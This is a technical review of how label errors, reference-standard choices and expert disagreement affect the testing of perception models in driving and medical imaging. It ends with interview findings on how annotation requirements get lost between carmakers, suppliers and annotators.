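Mues, Gerard and Howar (2020), in *Identification of Spurious Labels in Machine Learning Data Sets using N-Version Validation*, trained three networks to mark the car's own lane and other drivable lanes in BDD100K, a large set of American driving videos. They took the majority answer for each pixel. An image counted as being in strong agreement only if this vote differed from the label on no more than 6.5% of its pixels. The threshold picks out images worth inspecting, but a person still has to decide whether the label or the vote is wrong.

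Mues and colleagues found strong agreement on only 8,488 images, which they put at 42% of 20,000. This share is not a label error rate, and it may be wrong, because the counts in their categories add up to 10,051. Either about half of the images fit no category, as the team believes, or the set held only about 10,000 images and the share in strong agreement was 85%.

In individual examples, sometimes the label was wrong and sometimes the networks were. On one roundabout, the label marked the whole surface as the car's own lane, while the networks correctly separated some of the other lanes. On a one-way street with three lanes, the label correctly distinguished the lanes, but the networks treated all three as the car's own. Annotators had labelled a similar street that way elsewhere in the dataset, and the networks had apparently learned to do the same. Replacing the label here with the majority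 vote would have introduced an error.

The three networks agreed with one another on 96% to 98% of pixels. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they share the same training labels and the same type of feature extractor. Mues and colleagues do not see the high agreement as a problem for the vote.

Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network to find label errors that they had deliberately introduced. For each labelled object, they introduced an error with 20% probability, by deleting the label, giving it the wrong class, or adding a label for an object that does not exist. The network received the image, the altered labels and a second network's predictions, and learned to mark the errors.

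On Cityscapes images with 3,106 injected errors, the method found 96% of the errors, and 40% of its reports were correct. It found 70% of 459 real errors, but only 7% of its reports were correct. A reviewer would have to check about 15 reports to find one real error, compared with two or three to find an injected one.

Even the 70% is probably too favourable. The team found the 459 real errors by reviewing proposals from an older method and from its own, so it missed any error that neither method proposed. The network also did slightly better on injected errors without the image. It seems to work mainly by comparing the labels with the second network's predictions. If so, it cannot detect an error that the second network has learned to reproduce.

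The four-dataset audit allowed a fairer comparison because its real errors did not come from the methods under test. Penquitt and colleagues compared three specialised methods for finding label errors with a simple alternative, which takes every detection that matches no label and sorts them by the detector's confidence. The simple ranking gave the best balance of precision and recall on all four datasets. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its proposals were correct. This suggests that methods that look strong on injected errors need testing on real ones before a safety case relies on them.

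Ranking a detector's proposed boxes cannot reveal a person for whom the detector never proposed one. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, this left up to 44% of the errors undiscovered among people at least 25 pixels tall, and up to 66% when smaller people were included. When Penquitt and colleagues shortened the review by asking 11 people only whether a box held a pedestrian, the answers introduced several hundred new errors. This took about 38 seconds of work per box, compared with about 125 seconds for the full set of questions. The low-effort strategies added more errors than they removed.

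### Retraining on changed labels

Researchers measure how label errors affect a detector by keeping the images and training procedure fixed, changing the labels and training again, because counting the errors does not show their effect. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, using KITTI MoSeg, a subset of KITTI with 1,449 frames and 7,459 boxes around cars and vans.

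They sorted the errors they saw into four types: vehicles without a box, boxes without a vehicle, badly fitting boxes, and boxes that extend over hidden parts of a vehicle. They noticed missing and empty boxes in nuScenes as well but did not measure how common they were. They then relabelled MoSeg under three sets of criteria:

- C1 sets measurable limits. A box must be at least 15 pixels wide and high, contain all visible parts to within 3 pixels, and exclude hidden parts. A vehicle needs a box if more than 20% of one side is visible.
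- C2 asks for every vehicle that the annotator can identify, with the same 3-pixel limit.
- C3 keeps the original boxes but removes those with no visible vehicle in them, and duplicates.

C2 produced 9,530 boxes. C3 left 6,829, so 630 of the original boxes (8.4%) were spurious, though the text of the paper gives 612. Under every set of criteria, about a tenth of the labels still depended on the annotator's judgement. For example, the 3-pixel tolerance allows a box of 18 by 18 pixels around a 15-pixel vehicle, which makes its area 44% too large.

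Chan and colleagues trained three detectors on each version of the labels and tested each of them on all four versions. The scores below are mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | Training labels | Tested on original labels | Tested on C2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.802 | 0.809 |
| Faster R-CNN | C2 | 0.780 | 0.853 |
| YOLOv5 | Original | 0.799 | 0.753 |
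| YOLOv5 | C2 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| DETR | Original | 0.661 | 0.646 |
| DETR | C2 | 0.700 | 0.755 |

All three detectors improved by 0.04 to 0.11 on the C2 test after training on C2 labels. For Faster R-CNN, this improvement did not show up with the original test labels. An engineer testing only with those labels would have preferred the version trained on the original labels, although it did worse on the test that counted every identifiable vehicle.

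The experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from better labels or from more labels, because C2 has 40% more training boxes than the original. The same drawing habits in the C2 training and test labels may also have helped, but they don't fully explain the improvement, since Faster R-CNN and DETR did better on the C1 test after training on C2 than after training on C1. (The published C1 results for YOLOv5 repeat three values from another row, probably because of a copying error.) Each combination of detector and labels was trained only once, so differences of less than about 0.01 may well be due to chance.

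C3 is closer to changing one thing at a time, because it only removes boxes. It removed 255 spurious boxes, or 6%, from the training data. YOLOv5 improved slightly on every version of the test, while DETR got worse on all of them, by 0.03 to 0.04. Faster R-CNN improved on the original and C3 tests and got worse on C1 and C2. Chan and colleagues conclude that removing such boxes helps YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN improved only under test labels that leave out many real vehicles.

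Removing spurious boxes from the test labels had a larger effect than removing them from the training labels. Faster R-CNN trained on the original labels scored 0.802 on the original test and 0.882 on the C3 test. Both tests used the same images, but the C3 labels left out 333 vehicles that nobody can see, so missing them no longer lowered the network's score. Chan and colleagues suggest that such higher scores could improve public confidence in automated driving. The correction is justified, but it does not improve the network's ability to detect vehicles.

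Evidence from COCO is also mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022) gave annotators fuller descriptions and examples and had them relabel COCO and another large dataset, Google Open Images. The researchers then trained five models on the old and new labels. Results improved on Open Images, but only some performance measures improved on COCO.

### Old detectors, new test labels

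In the four-dataset audit, Penquitt and colleagues kept the same detectors and replaced only the test labels. On COCO, most scores fell by up to about five points out of 100, mainly because the new labels include more small objects. They conclude that the detectors' ranking stays largely stable, which is a fair conclusion for COCO and Pascal VOC.

Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels lost more than half their scores when scored against revised labels: RT-DETR fell from 78.5 to 27.3, YOLOv8 from 74.7 to 26.7 and Faster R-CNN from 65.3 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a large model that finds objects from a text description and had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. It moved from fourth place to first, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects that KITTI's annotators had left unlabelled.

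The other three detectors more likely lost points because they had learned from KITTI which objects to leave out, such as those in the "don't care" regions, than because the new test was harder. A harder test should have lowered Grounding DINO's score too. The comparison is not controlled, because Grounding DINO also differs from the others in design and in the rest of its training. Settling the question would require training the same detector on the original and the new KITTI labels and comparing what it finds in the "don't care" regions.

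### Random and systematic errors in training

Engineers often say that neural networks tolerate random label errors but learn systematic ones. An illustrative calculation shows why this could be true. Suppose annotators skip 10% of pedestrians at random. A detector that has learned the labels well will give a typical pedestrian a confidence of about 0.9, because nine in ten were labelled, and will still report that person if its threshold is 0.5. Now suppose annotators skip only people in deep shadow, who make up 5% of pedestrians, and miss 60% of them. Only 3% of the labels are missing, but the detector's confidence for people in deep shadow falls to about 0.4 and it reports none of them.

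By this reasoning, the error rate that matters is the rate among items the network treats as similar. Random errors are harmless only while that rate stays well below the point where the detector's output changes. An overall limit on label errors does not guarantee this, and in the example it would favour the more dangerous dataset.

The evidence that networks learn systematic errors is fairly strong. It includes the KITTI detectors, the three-lane street and work by Northcutt and colleagues, who found that larger networks reproduce ImageNet's wrong labels more often than smaller ones and match the corrected labels less often. The researchers judge these errors to be mainly systematic. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by just 6%. Correcting the errors at their present rate did not change the ranking, so the danger is greater for datasets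 with poorer labels than ImageNet's.

The other half of the claim has weaker support. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues cite evidence that training on inaccurately placed boxes made detectors perform worse (Bär and colleagues, 2023) and that simulated errors in object outlines also reduced performance (Grad and colleagues, 2024). They accept that small position errors may be tolerable, but expect missing and misclassified objects to seriously disrupt learning. The C3 experiment does not settle the question either, because its spurious boxes were probably not random.

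A direct test would put the same number of errors into two copies of a training set, scattered at random in one and concentrated on one kind of scene in the other. It would then test the model trained on each copy against carefully checked labels, with a separate score for that kind of scene. None of these audits or relabelling experiments did this. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues injected random errors, but to train a network that finds them, not to measure how they affect a detector. Until a project has run such a test on its own data, it has little basis for exempting random errors from its label requirements.

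### Labels made by machines

Software already produces some of the labels in these datasets. KITTI MoSeg's boxes come from a script that projects KITTI's 3D boxes onto the image and filters the result. A projected box appears even when a van completely hides the car, which may explain many of the 630 spurious boxes. This is a systematic fault in a script, like the stray pixel in Borg and colleagues' simulator, so the team can correct it across the whole dataset at once.

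Large vision models raise a harder problem because nobody can read the rule they follow. The four-dataset audit gives some idea of how well Grounding DINO would annotate. Against the new human labels, it scored 52.1 on COCO, 43.8 on Cityscapes and 39.4 on KITTI, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. These scores combine missed objects, false alarms and loose boxes, so they are not label error rates, but they are too low to use the model's output as test labels without review.

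The model is more useful as an assistant. On COCO, its unmatched detections included 98% of the label errors, but only about one in 48 of those detections pointed to a real error. Keeping only the more confident detections raised that share to 38%, but they covered just 51% of the errors. Anyone who wants nearly complete labels from such a model must therefore pay people to reject many false proposals.

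People who review proposed labels also tend to accept them. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators classify some objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the share who chose that class by 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and by 7 points for Pascal VOC, but had no such effect for KITTI. These suggestions came from other annotators, but a machine's suggestions could well have a similar effect. If reviewers are checking a model's labels, a high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the labels are right, and it would be sensible to have some items labelled from scratch.

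A detector may also miss the same objects as the machine-made labels it learned from, and a test against those labels would not record the shared misses. Penquitt and colleagues did not train a detector on Grounding DINO's labels, so their results do not show how much the two sets of misses overlap. The detectors trained on KITTI's human labels give reason to expect a large overlap, because a model that learns from incomplete labels tends to repeat the omissions.

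### Choosing a design for a safety case

An engineer can use each kind of study to support a different claim:

| Design | What it can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample checked against the guideline | The rate of annotation errors | Guideline mismatches and specification insufficiencies |
| Full relabelling under a new rule | How far the old labels depart from that rule | Whether either rule suits the intended function |
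| Software-guided search | Particular errors to correct | The total number of errors, and those the software shares |
| Retraining on changed labels | The effect of the change on one detector | Which kind of error was responsible, if several changed |
| New test labels for an existing detector | How much its score depends on the labels | What the detector would have learned from better labels |

A sound audit of the detector at the pedestrian crossing would begin with the braking requirement. The engineers could draw images at random from recordings made within 50 metres of a crossing and have reviewers mark everyone the car would have to stop for, and anything those people are pushing. Reviewers should have the laser scans and later frames, but not see the original labels or any detector's output until they finish. The engineers could then compare the two sets of labels separately for daylight,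 shadow and rain, and sort the differences by whether the original annotator followed the guideline.

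## When expert annotators disagree

Two careful people can follow the same guideline and still label an image differently. Medicine has the best evidence on what such disagreements mean, because specialists often read the same image independently, and a biopsy or later diagnosis sometimes shows who was right. Doctors call the method used to determine the correct answer the reference standard. It can be one specialist's report, a panel's vote or a laboratory test, and a device's measured performance depends on which one its developers choose.

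### Majority vote and adjudication

An early comparison concerned diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade it from a photograph of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication.

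The specialists' consensus was "moderate" or worse for 210 images. A majority vote of their first grades had caught 185 of these (88%) and had graded 22 of the other 25 as having no retinopathy. The usual measure of agreement barely reflects these misses. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones, was 0.91 between the vote and the consensus.

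Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist examined why their majority vote differed from the consensus in 193 cases. In 69 cases (36%), the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In 39 cases (20%), the disagreement was over whether a spot was a lesion or an artefact such as dust on the lens, and the ophthalmologists had usually mistaken an artefact for disease. Another 30 cases (16%) involved disagreement over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is "mild" or "moderate", and 26 involved disagreement over how extensive the lesions were.

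These causes need different remedies. A second look can correct an annotation error such as a missed microaneurysm. Disagreement about the extent of the lesions comes partly from the specification, because the standard definitions did not settle, for example, whether numerous haemorrhages made a case moderate or severe. The specialists had to agree on more precise definitions before they could agree on grades.

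They also found that they had been using two rules for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The protocol called for a referral if fatty deposits lay within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye), but some of the specialists had used two disc diameters. Adjudication corrected this in the test set, but the images used to tune the model were still labelled under the two-diameter rule. The team therefore tuned and tested the model on different definitions of the disease.

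The reference standard also affected the model's scores. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for moderate or worse retinopathy, which is the probability that a model scores a random diseased image higher than a random image without the disease:

| Model | Tested against majority vote | Tested against adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
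| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The choice of labels made more difference for mild or worse retinopathy. Sharper images hardly improved the AUC when the labels came from the majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when they came from the consensus. In the original low-resolution images, a microaneurysm could be smaller than one pixel. A model with sharper images can find it, but if the majority overlooked it, the finding probably won't be scored as correct.

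Even a consensus label can be wrong about the patient. Krause and colleagues point out that a proper diagnosis of macular oedema generally needs stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three specialists who agree about a flat photograph can therefore all be wrong about the swelling.

### Agreement in recent studies

Specialists tend to agree best on whether a distinct object is present. In *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases*, two neuroradiologists classifying lesions reached a kappa of 0.963. Agreement is lower when readers divide a continuum into grades. Five radiologists in *Beyond Cancer Detection* had a kappa of 0.68 for breast density and 0.54 for how strongly normal breast tissue takes up a contrast agent. Pathologists grading prostate cancer in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy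 reporting* had a kappa of 0.63. In *HistoBreastCAD*, two readers of breast tissue samples agreed on only 63 of 95 images, a kappa of 0.51, even though their categories included some as different as benign and invasive disease. The studies used different categories, so these figures give only a rough ranking.

Annotators can also agree on the class but draw different outlines. In *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, two annotators had a kappa of 0.694 for whether a rectal tumour had grown into nearby veins. The regions they drew matched poorly, with Dice coefficients (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) of 0.653 for the tumour inside the vein and 0.321 for the widened vessel. These correspond to IoUs of roughly 0.48 and 0.19, so either annotator's outlines would typically fail a test that required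 an IoU of 0.5 with the other's.

Even when readers use the same scale, the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. The review *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy* cites multicentre data on a five-point scale for prostate scans. Among men with a score of 4, the risk of significant cancer ranged from 23% to 68% across centres. A device that perfectly reproduces one hospital's scores could therefore mislead doctors at another.

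### The intended use fixes the reference standard

Labels should come from radiologists if a device is meant to find what a radiologist would report, and from biopsies and patient follow-up if it is meant to find cancer. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) uses both kinds of label in one dataset, with radiology reports for the visible features and pathology reports for cancer.

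The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, counted the readings on which an AI system and a radiologist disagreed. In 49% of those involving consultants and 60% of those involving junior residents, the AI was right and the radiologist had missed a cancer. If the radiologists' readings had been the labels, each of these would have counted as a false alarm.

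A case from BreastScreen Norway shows how much depends on the exact wording. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI models on old mammograms. One woman was diagnosed with a 12 mm invasive tumour after her third mammogram showed a distortion. Screening radiologists had read her mammogram from two years earlier as negative, but both models gave it a risk score in the top 10% and marked the place where the tumour was later found. Two radiologists then reviewed the earlier images knowing where the cancer was, and still saw nothing there.

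| What the device should find | Reference standard | Verdict on the earlier mark |
|---|---|---|
| What a radiologist would report | The screening radiologists' reading | False alarm |
| What a radiologist can see with hindsight | The later review | False alarm |
| Cancer diagnosed before the next screening | Biopsy, and follow-up until then | False alarm |
| Cancer diagnosed within three years | Biopsy, and 36 months of follow-up | Correct |

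For a device meant to catch cancers earlier, the last row comes closest to the intended function. However, a biopsy proves that the woman had cancer at diagnosis, not that she had it two years earlier. The matching marks make coincidence unlikely, but the models may have reacted to tissue that only later became cancerous.

The label also has to include the cancer's location. On examinations from four years before diagnosis, one of the models gave high scores to 43 women in the study but marked the right place in only 26 of them. If the label were just "cancer within four years" for the whole examination, the other 17 would also count as correct.

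The length of follow-up matters just as much for the radiologists. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, calculated the share of cancers that Swedish screening radiologists had detected. It was 93% if "cancer" meant a diagnosis within 12 months, 73% within 24 months, 54% within 36 and 33% within 48. The radiologists' decisions were the same each time. If they were required to detect at least 80% of cancers, they would pass under the first definition and fail under the other three.

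Three AI systems did worse than the radiologists over the shorter follow-up periods and about as well at 36 months. This is partly because cancers diagnosed soon after a mammogram are mostly those that radiologists spotted, since a recall leads to a biopsy. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, notes that nobody examined the women whom only the AI would have recalled. The biopsy standard therefore still depends partly on the radiologists. Schurz and colleagues consider 36 months the shortest follow-up that avoids favouring radiologists, but a longer period also includes more cancers that did not exist when the mammogram was taken.

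Many marks are wrong under the cancer standard too. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 mammograms that both models had scored in the top 5% although the women stayed free of cancer for up to six years. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are usually harmless. Two radiologists who knew that none of the women had cancer rated 25 of 60 mammograms as less than clearly normal without earlier images for comparison. They did so for only 4 of another 60 that had earlier images. A specification based on what a radiologist would report should therefore include what other information the radiologist has.

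### The score ceiling

Disagreement limits the score that a device can reach. Suppose five readers classify 100 scans, agree unanimously on 80 and split three to two on the other 20. If testers compare a device with one randomly chosen reader per scan, the best it can do is to side with the majority every time. Its expected agreement is then

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.92.

No device could reliably meet a requirement of 95%. But if the testers used the majority's answer as the label, a device that always gave that answer would score 100%. The limit on the score comes from how the testers use the labels, so they can remove it without making the device any safer.

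Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, estimate such ceilings for object detectors. They used 5,000 everyday photographs from the LVIS dataset that two people had annotated independently. They treated one person's boxes as a detector's output and the other's as ground truth, swapped the roles at random, and calculated the mean average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In 1,000 random samples of 500 images, the 95% interval was 62.6 to 67.5 out of 100. A leading detector scored 66.8, so they conclude that label quality now limits results on LVIS more than the models do.

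For chest X-rays with three annotators per image, they converted a measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha (α), into a score with a formula fitted to other datasets:

score = 0.836 α + 0.197.

This gave a ceiling of 44 to 50, while the best detector scored 31. The formula is only approximate, because perfect agreement (α = 1) would give a score of 1.03, above the maximum of 1. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that disagreement was not the main factor limiting those detectors' scores.

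A good detector can exceed the ceiling, although Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst call it an upper bound. Suppose each of two annotators overlooks a random tenth of the objects and makes no other mistakes. Measured against the first annotator's labels, the second finds 90% of the labelled objects, and 10% of the second's boxes count as false alarms. A perfect detector would find all the labelled objects with the same share of false alarms, so it would score higher than the second annotator. A detector can also beat the ceiling by learning a labelling habit that most annotators share, as Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge, but beating it that way would not be evidence of safety.

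Engineers who set a required score should find out how well one annotator scores against another. If the requirement is much higher than that, they need better labels or a clearer specification before a test result can mean much. They should not simply lower the requirement to match the annotators, because the hazard stays the same. *Detection of macrovesicular steatosis in hematoxylin and eosin-stained histological images* describes software that measures fat in liver samples, which helps surgeons decide whether to accept a donor organ. Its developers argue that the software's agreement with pathologists is near the limit set by the reference standard. They may be right, but surgeons still need to know whether the software's overestimates, 26.5% in the validation group, are acceptable.

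### One label or the spread of opinions

Adjudication gives testers one answer for each item, recovers findings that individuals miss and makes experts spell out their definitions. Adjudicating even a small share of the data can help. Krause and colleagues improved their model by adjudicating only 0.22% of the development images and using those to tune it. A single standard also makes hospitals easier to compare. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing prostate software, has a lead pathologist re-read a sample from each group of patients. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a poor result at one hospital came from the software or from the local pathologists.

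A single label can weaken a safety argument because it hides both the experts' doubt and any error they share. If the lead pathologist habitually grades too low, the reference standard will be too low for every hospital. Majorities can also be wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, which was right in ten. Agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI, but this is weak evidence of better labels because people tend to accept suggested answers. Developers who adjudicate disagreements should keep the independent first readings and report results on the disputed items separately.

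The alternative is to record how the readers split, for example as "tumour: three readers of five". Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often an AI system would agree with another qualified reader instead of with a consensus. At a spot where such a reader would mark a cell nucleus with probability *p*, the expected agreement is *p* if the AI marks one and 1 − *p* if it does not. The AI's score is the average over all spots.

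Five readers labelled 1,144 spots twice, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. The AI's average agreement with the readers was 54.7% both times. Even so, 19.6% of the paired readings switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. The average didn't show this because the switches nearly cancelled out, with 515 in one direction and 503 in the other. The estimated agreement without suggestions also ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions. The data came from only five patients, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, but they are a good reason to publish individual readings.

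Olayinka stresses that agreement is not accuracy, and this is the main weakness of the approach in a safety case. If one reader in five sees a tumour, the chance of a tumour is not necessarily 20%, because that reader may be the only one who recognises a rare sign. Someone also has to decide when the device should raise an alarm. That depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall, which adding more readers cannot determine. If a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful, a recall is justified whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

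### Abstaining or rewriting the specification

A device could also give no answer and pass the case to a person. Some already do so when the image is poor. A mammography developer interviewed by Laher, Brackstone and colleagues for *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022) does not process images that its tool cannot read. Extending this to images on which experts would disagree is appealing because it avoids false certainty. Screening programmes do something similar with human readers. In Norway, a mammogram goes to a consensus meeting unless both radiologists find it clearly normal.

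However, disputed images differ systematically from the rest. In the retinopathy study, the specialists' majority vote and their consensus differed on 113 images, and 104 of these showed some retinopathy according to the consensus. A device that abstained on those 113 images would leave out 31% of the images with the disease. If the testers also dropped them, the score would not reflect those patients. A safety requirement should therefore limit how often the device may abstain, and count each abstention as a failure unless someone can take over in time. A hospital can usually arrange that within days, but when a car is approaching a pedestrian, someone would have to take over within a second or two.

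When experts disagree because they are answering different questions, the right response is to rewrite the specification. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst recommend settling such questions before annotation begins. In one of their photographs, one annotator included a drawer in the box around a cupboard and the other left it out. Driving datasets differ in a similar way over how to label a bicycle that someone is pushing. One sentence in the guideline can settle such a dispute, whereas adjudicating image by image would mean deciding the same question thousands of times.

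However, the retina specialists could have ended their dispute over macular oedema by adopting a distance of either one disc diameter or two, and agreement would have risen equally. Only evidence about which patients go on to lose their sight can show which distance is safer. A new rule also can't help when the image lacks the information, as with swelling in a flat photograph, so the specification then has to require a different scan.

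## What engineers and annotation suppliers report

The retina specialists found they were using two rules by discussing the same photographs together. In the car industry, the people who know what a label is for and the people who draw it often work for different companies. Researchers in Gothenburg interviewed engineers and annotation suppliers about how labelling instructions reach annotators and what goes wrong on the way.

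### Two rounds of interviews

The first round was seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022, with 19 participants from five companies in the Swedish car industry: three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation firm. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports what they said about working out and writing down what a system must do. A longer version, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues), adds safety and testing. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) uses the same interviews to study data, annotation and dealings between companies.

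The second round took place in 2024 and 2025. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from six companies and four research organisations in two European countries and the UK. The taxonomy paper by Saeeda and colleagues has the same table of participants, so the two papers count as one source of evidence. Both give the number of participants as 20, but the table lists 19 people, one of whom gave two interviews.

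Samples this small can show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also chose participants for their expertise, partly through their own contacts, and nearly all the participants work on driving in Europe. An employee of Kognic, the annotation supplier, co-wrote every paper except *RE for AI in Practice*. That probably helped with access, but Kognic has a commercial interest in the finding that clients write unclear instructions. More seriously, no participant has the job title of annotator, so most of what these papers report about annotators is second-hand.

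### From carmaker to annotator

One participant told Habibullah and colleagues that the carmaker analyses the hazards for the whole vehicle, derives safety requirements and makes them a condition of the supplier's contract. These requirements can be very abstract when they reach the supplier. An engineer at a supplier told Heyn and colleagues that customers typically ask that no pedestrian ever be missed, and that he breaks this down until each component has a requirement it can meet.

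One participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues could estimate from the car's function how accurate the perception software had to be, but not how precise the annotation had to be. The annotation precision needed depends on how the software works, so the software developers have to make a further "translation" from one requirement to the other. The participant warned that things easily get lost in that step.

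The annotation firm may then change the text again. An expert at one such firm told Saeeda and colleagues that clients often supply guidelines, which the firm frequently revises for efficiency. A university researcher said that carmakers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. Details can also be lost when the work stays in-house. An engineer at a carmaker said that in-house teams tend to pass them on in meetings and then forget them.

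This could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake, as in the example of the person pushing a bicycle. The carmaker requires that the car must not hit them. The supplier turns this into "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", the developers order a tight box around each pedestrian, and the annotation firm adds that boxes exclude carried or pushed objects. Each version looks like a reasonable reading of the one before, but the last leaves the bicycle's front wheel outside the box. An annotator who knew the box was for braking might have objected. A machine-learning expert in the second round recalled annotators saying they could do better if they knew what the labels would train.

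Annotators are often the first to notice a conflict because they look at the images. In one project, they had to label whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, and they didn't know what to do when the car was changing lanes or the road had two sets of lane lines. An annotator who is unsure can ask, guess or skip the item. Interviewees in the second round reported that annotators skip edge cases to meet quotas. A supervisor who reads the rule differently may also change the label. The client learns of the doubt only if somebody asks about it or records it.

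The annotation firm may be next to learn that the requirements and the data conflict. One participant described clients who send well-written requirements and then data that cannot meet them. The carmaker, which can change the specification, may learn of the conflict only when a test fails, and by then the cause is hard to trace. Seven of the 19 participants in the first round raised traceability problems. None of these studies followed a single requirement through the whole chain, so this order is an inference from separate accounts.

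Heyn and colleagues report that carmakers traditionally see the details of a supplier's work only at occasional joint reviews, and that changes can reopen commercial negotiations. One carmaker chose a more expensive supplier because the two could make changes without starting a commercial discussion. Heyn and colleagues recommend such partnerships over conventional purchasing. These partnerships make it easier for a supplier to admit that a requirement doesn't work, though a carmaker still needs someone of its own who is responsible for the answer.

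### Five difficulties with the instructions

Saeeda and colleagues group the problems they heard about into five challenges: edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources.

Edge cases, meaning rare or unclear situations, came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One example is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A worker standing in the lane is on foot, and the car must not hit him. But if the guideline describes pedestrians as people walking along or across the road, one annotator may include him and another may leave him out. The braking requirement can settle this question if somebody asks the people who wrote it. Adding a rule for each case makes the guideline longer, and a data scientist called it contradictory to want concise guidelines that cover every detail.

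Ambiguity affects ordinary cases too. A researcher pointed out that annotators can differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark "only visible parts". Participants in the first round had seen guidelines that didn't tell annotators what to do when they were unsure. An interviewee at a carmaker wondered whether a wrong label might be worse than one marked "unclear". In a test for missed pedestrians, an "unclear" label is safer only if engineers investigate those items instead of leaving them out of the score.

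Inconsistency was the main concern in the study by Heyn and colleagues. One engineer said that hundreds of annotators interpreted the specification differently, so the same type of object had different classes from one image to the next. He considered this a bigger problem than a box being two pixels out. Heyn and colleagues recommend focusing on consistency rather than pixel precision, and cite a workshop where practitioners voted consistency the most pressing annotation problem. The percentages they report imply that consistency received five of 31 votes and correctness four.

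The advice also depends on how the software uses the box, because a car that judges distance by a pedestrian's height in the image needs much tighter boxes than one with a stereo camera. Consistent labels can still be wrong, for example when every annotator leaves out the bicycle.

Limited resources make the other problems worse. A quality expert at an annotation firm told Saeeda and colleagues about a cut in manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. For a batch of 20,000 labels, that means 1,000 checks instead of 2,000. If reviewers find no faults, they can then rule out only fault rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, instead of 0.15%. Other interviewees said that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as proper labelling would have, and that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of one project's 3D annotations. These are individual recollections, and the researchers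 did not measure costs, labels or model performance.

### When the guideline changes mid-project

Saeeda and colleagues rate changing requirements as less urgent than edge cases or ambiguity, because they consider such changes less likely to cause a catastrophic failure. This is debatable, because a change halfway through a project can leave one dataset with two definitions of the same object.

Guidelines change partly because annotation uncovers cases nobody had thought of. They also change because laws, technology and clients' wishes do, and because carmakers work out some limits of the operational design domain (ODD) only during development. An expert at an annotation firm said that when a client wants a new property on each label, the firm has to send finished batches back for correction.

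The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) says that a team that changes its guidelines late has to correct all the data it has already annotated. *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023), which discusses the annotation of requirements documents, acknowledges that a team short of time may carry on without correcting the earlier annotations. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates, which only clarify the guideline, from modifications, which contradict existing rules or labels. It recommends that everyone with a stake in the project approve a modification, because reviewing or discarding earlier labels takes time and money.

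A clarification can require just as much rework. Even if a new sentence saying that construction workers are pedestrians contradicts no earlier rule, it contradicts the labels of every annotator who had guessed otherwise. Project managers therefore have to check a change against the existing labels as well as the old text.

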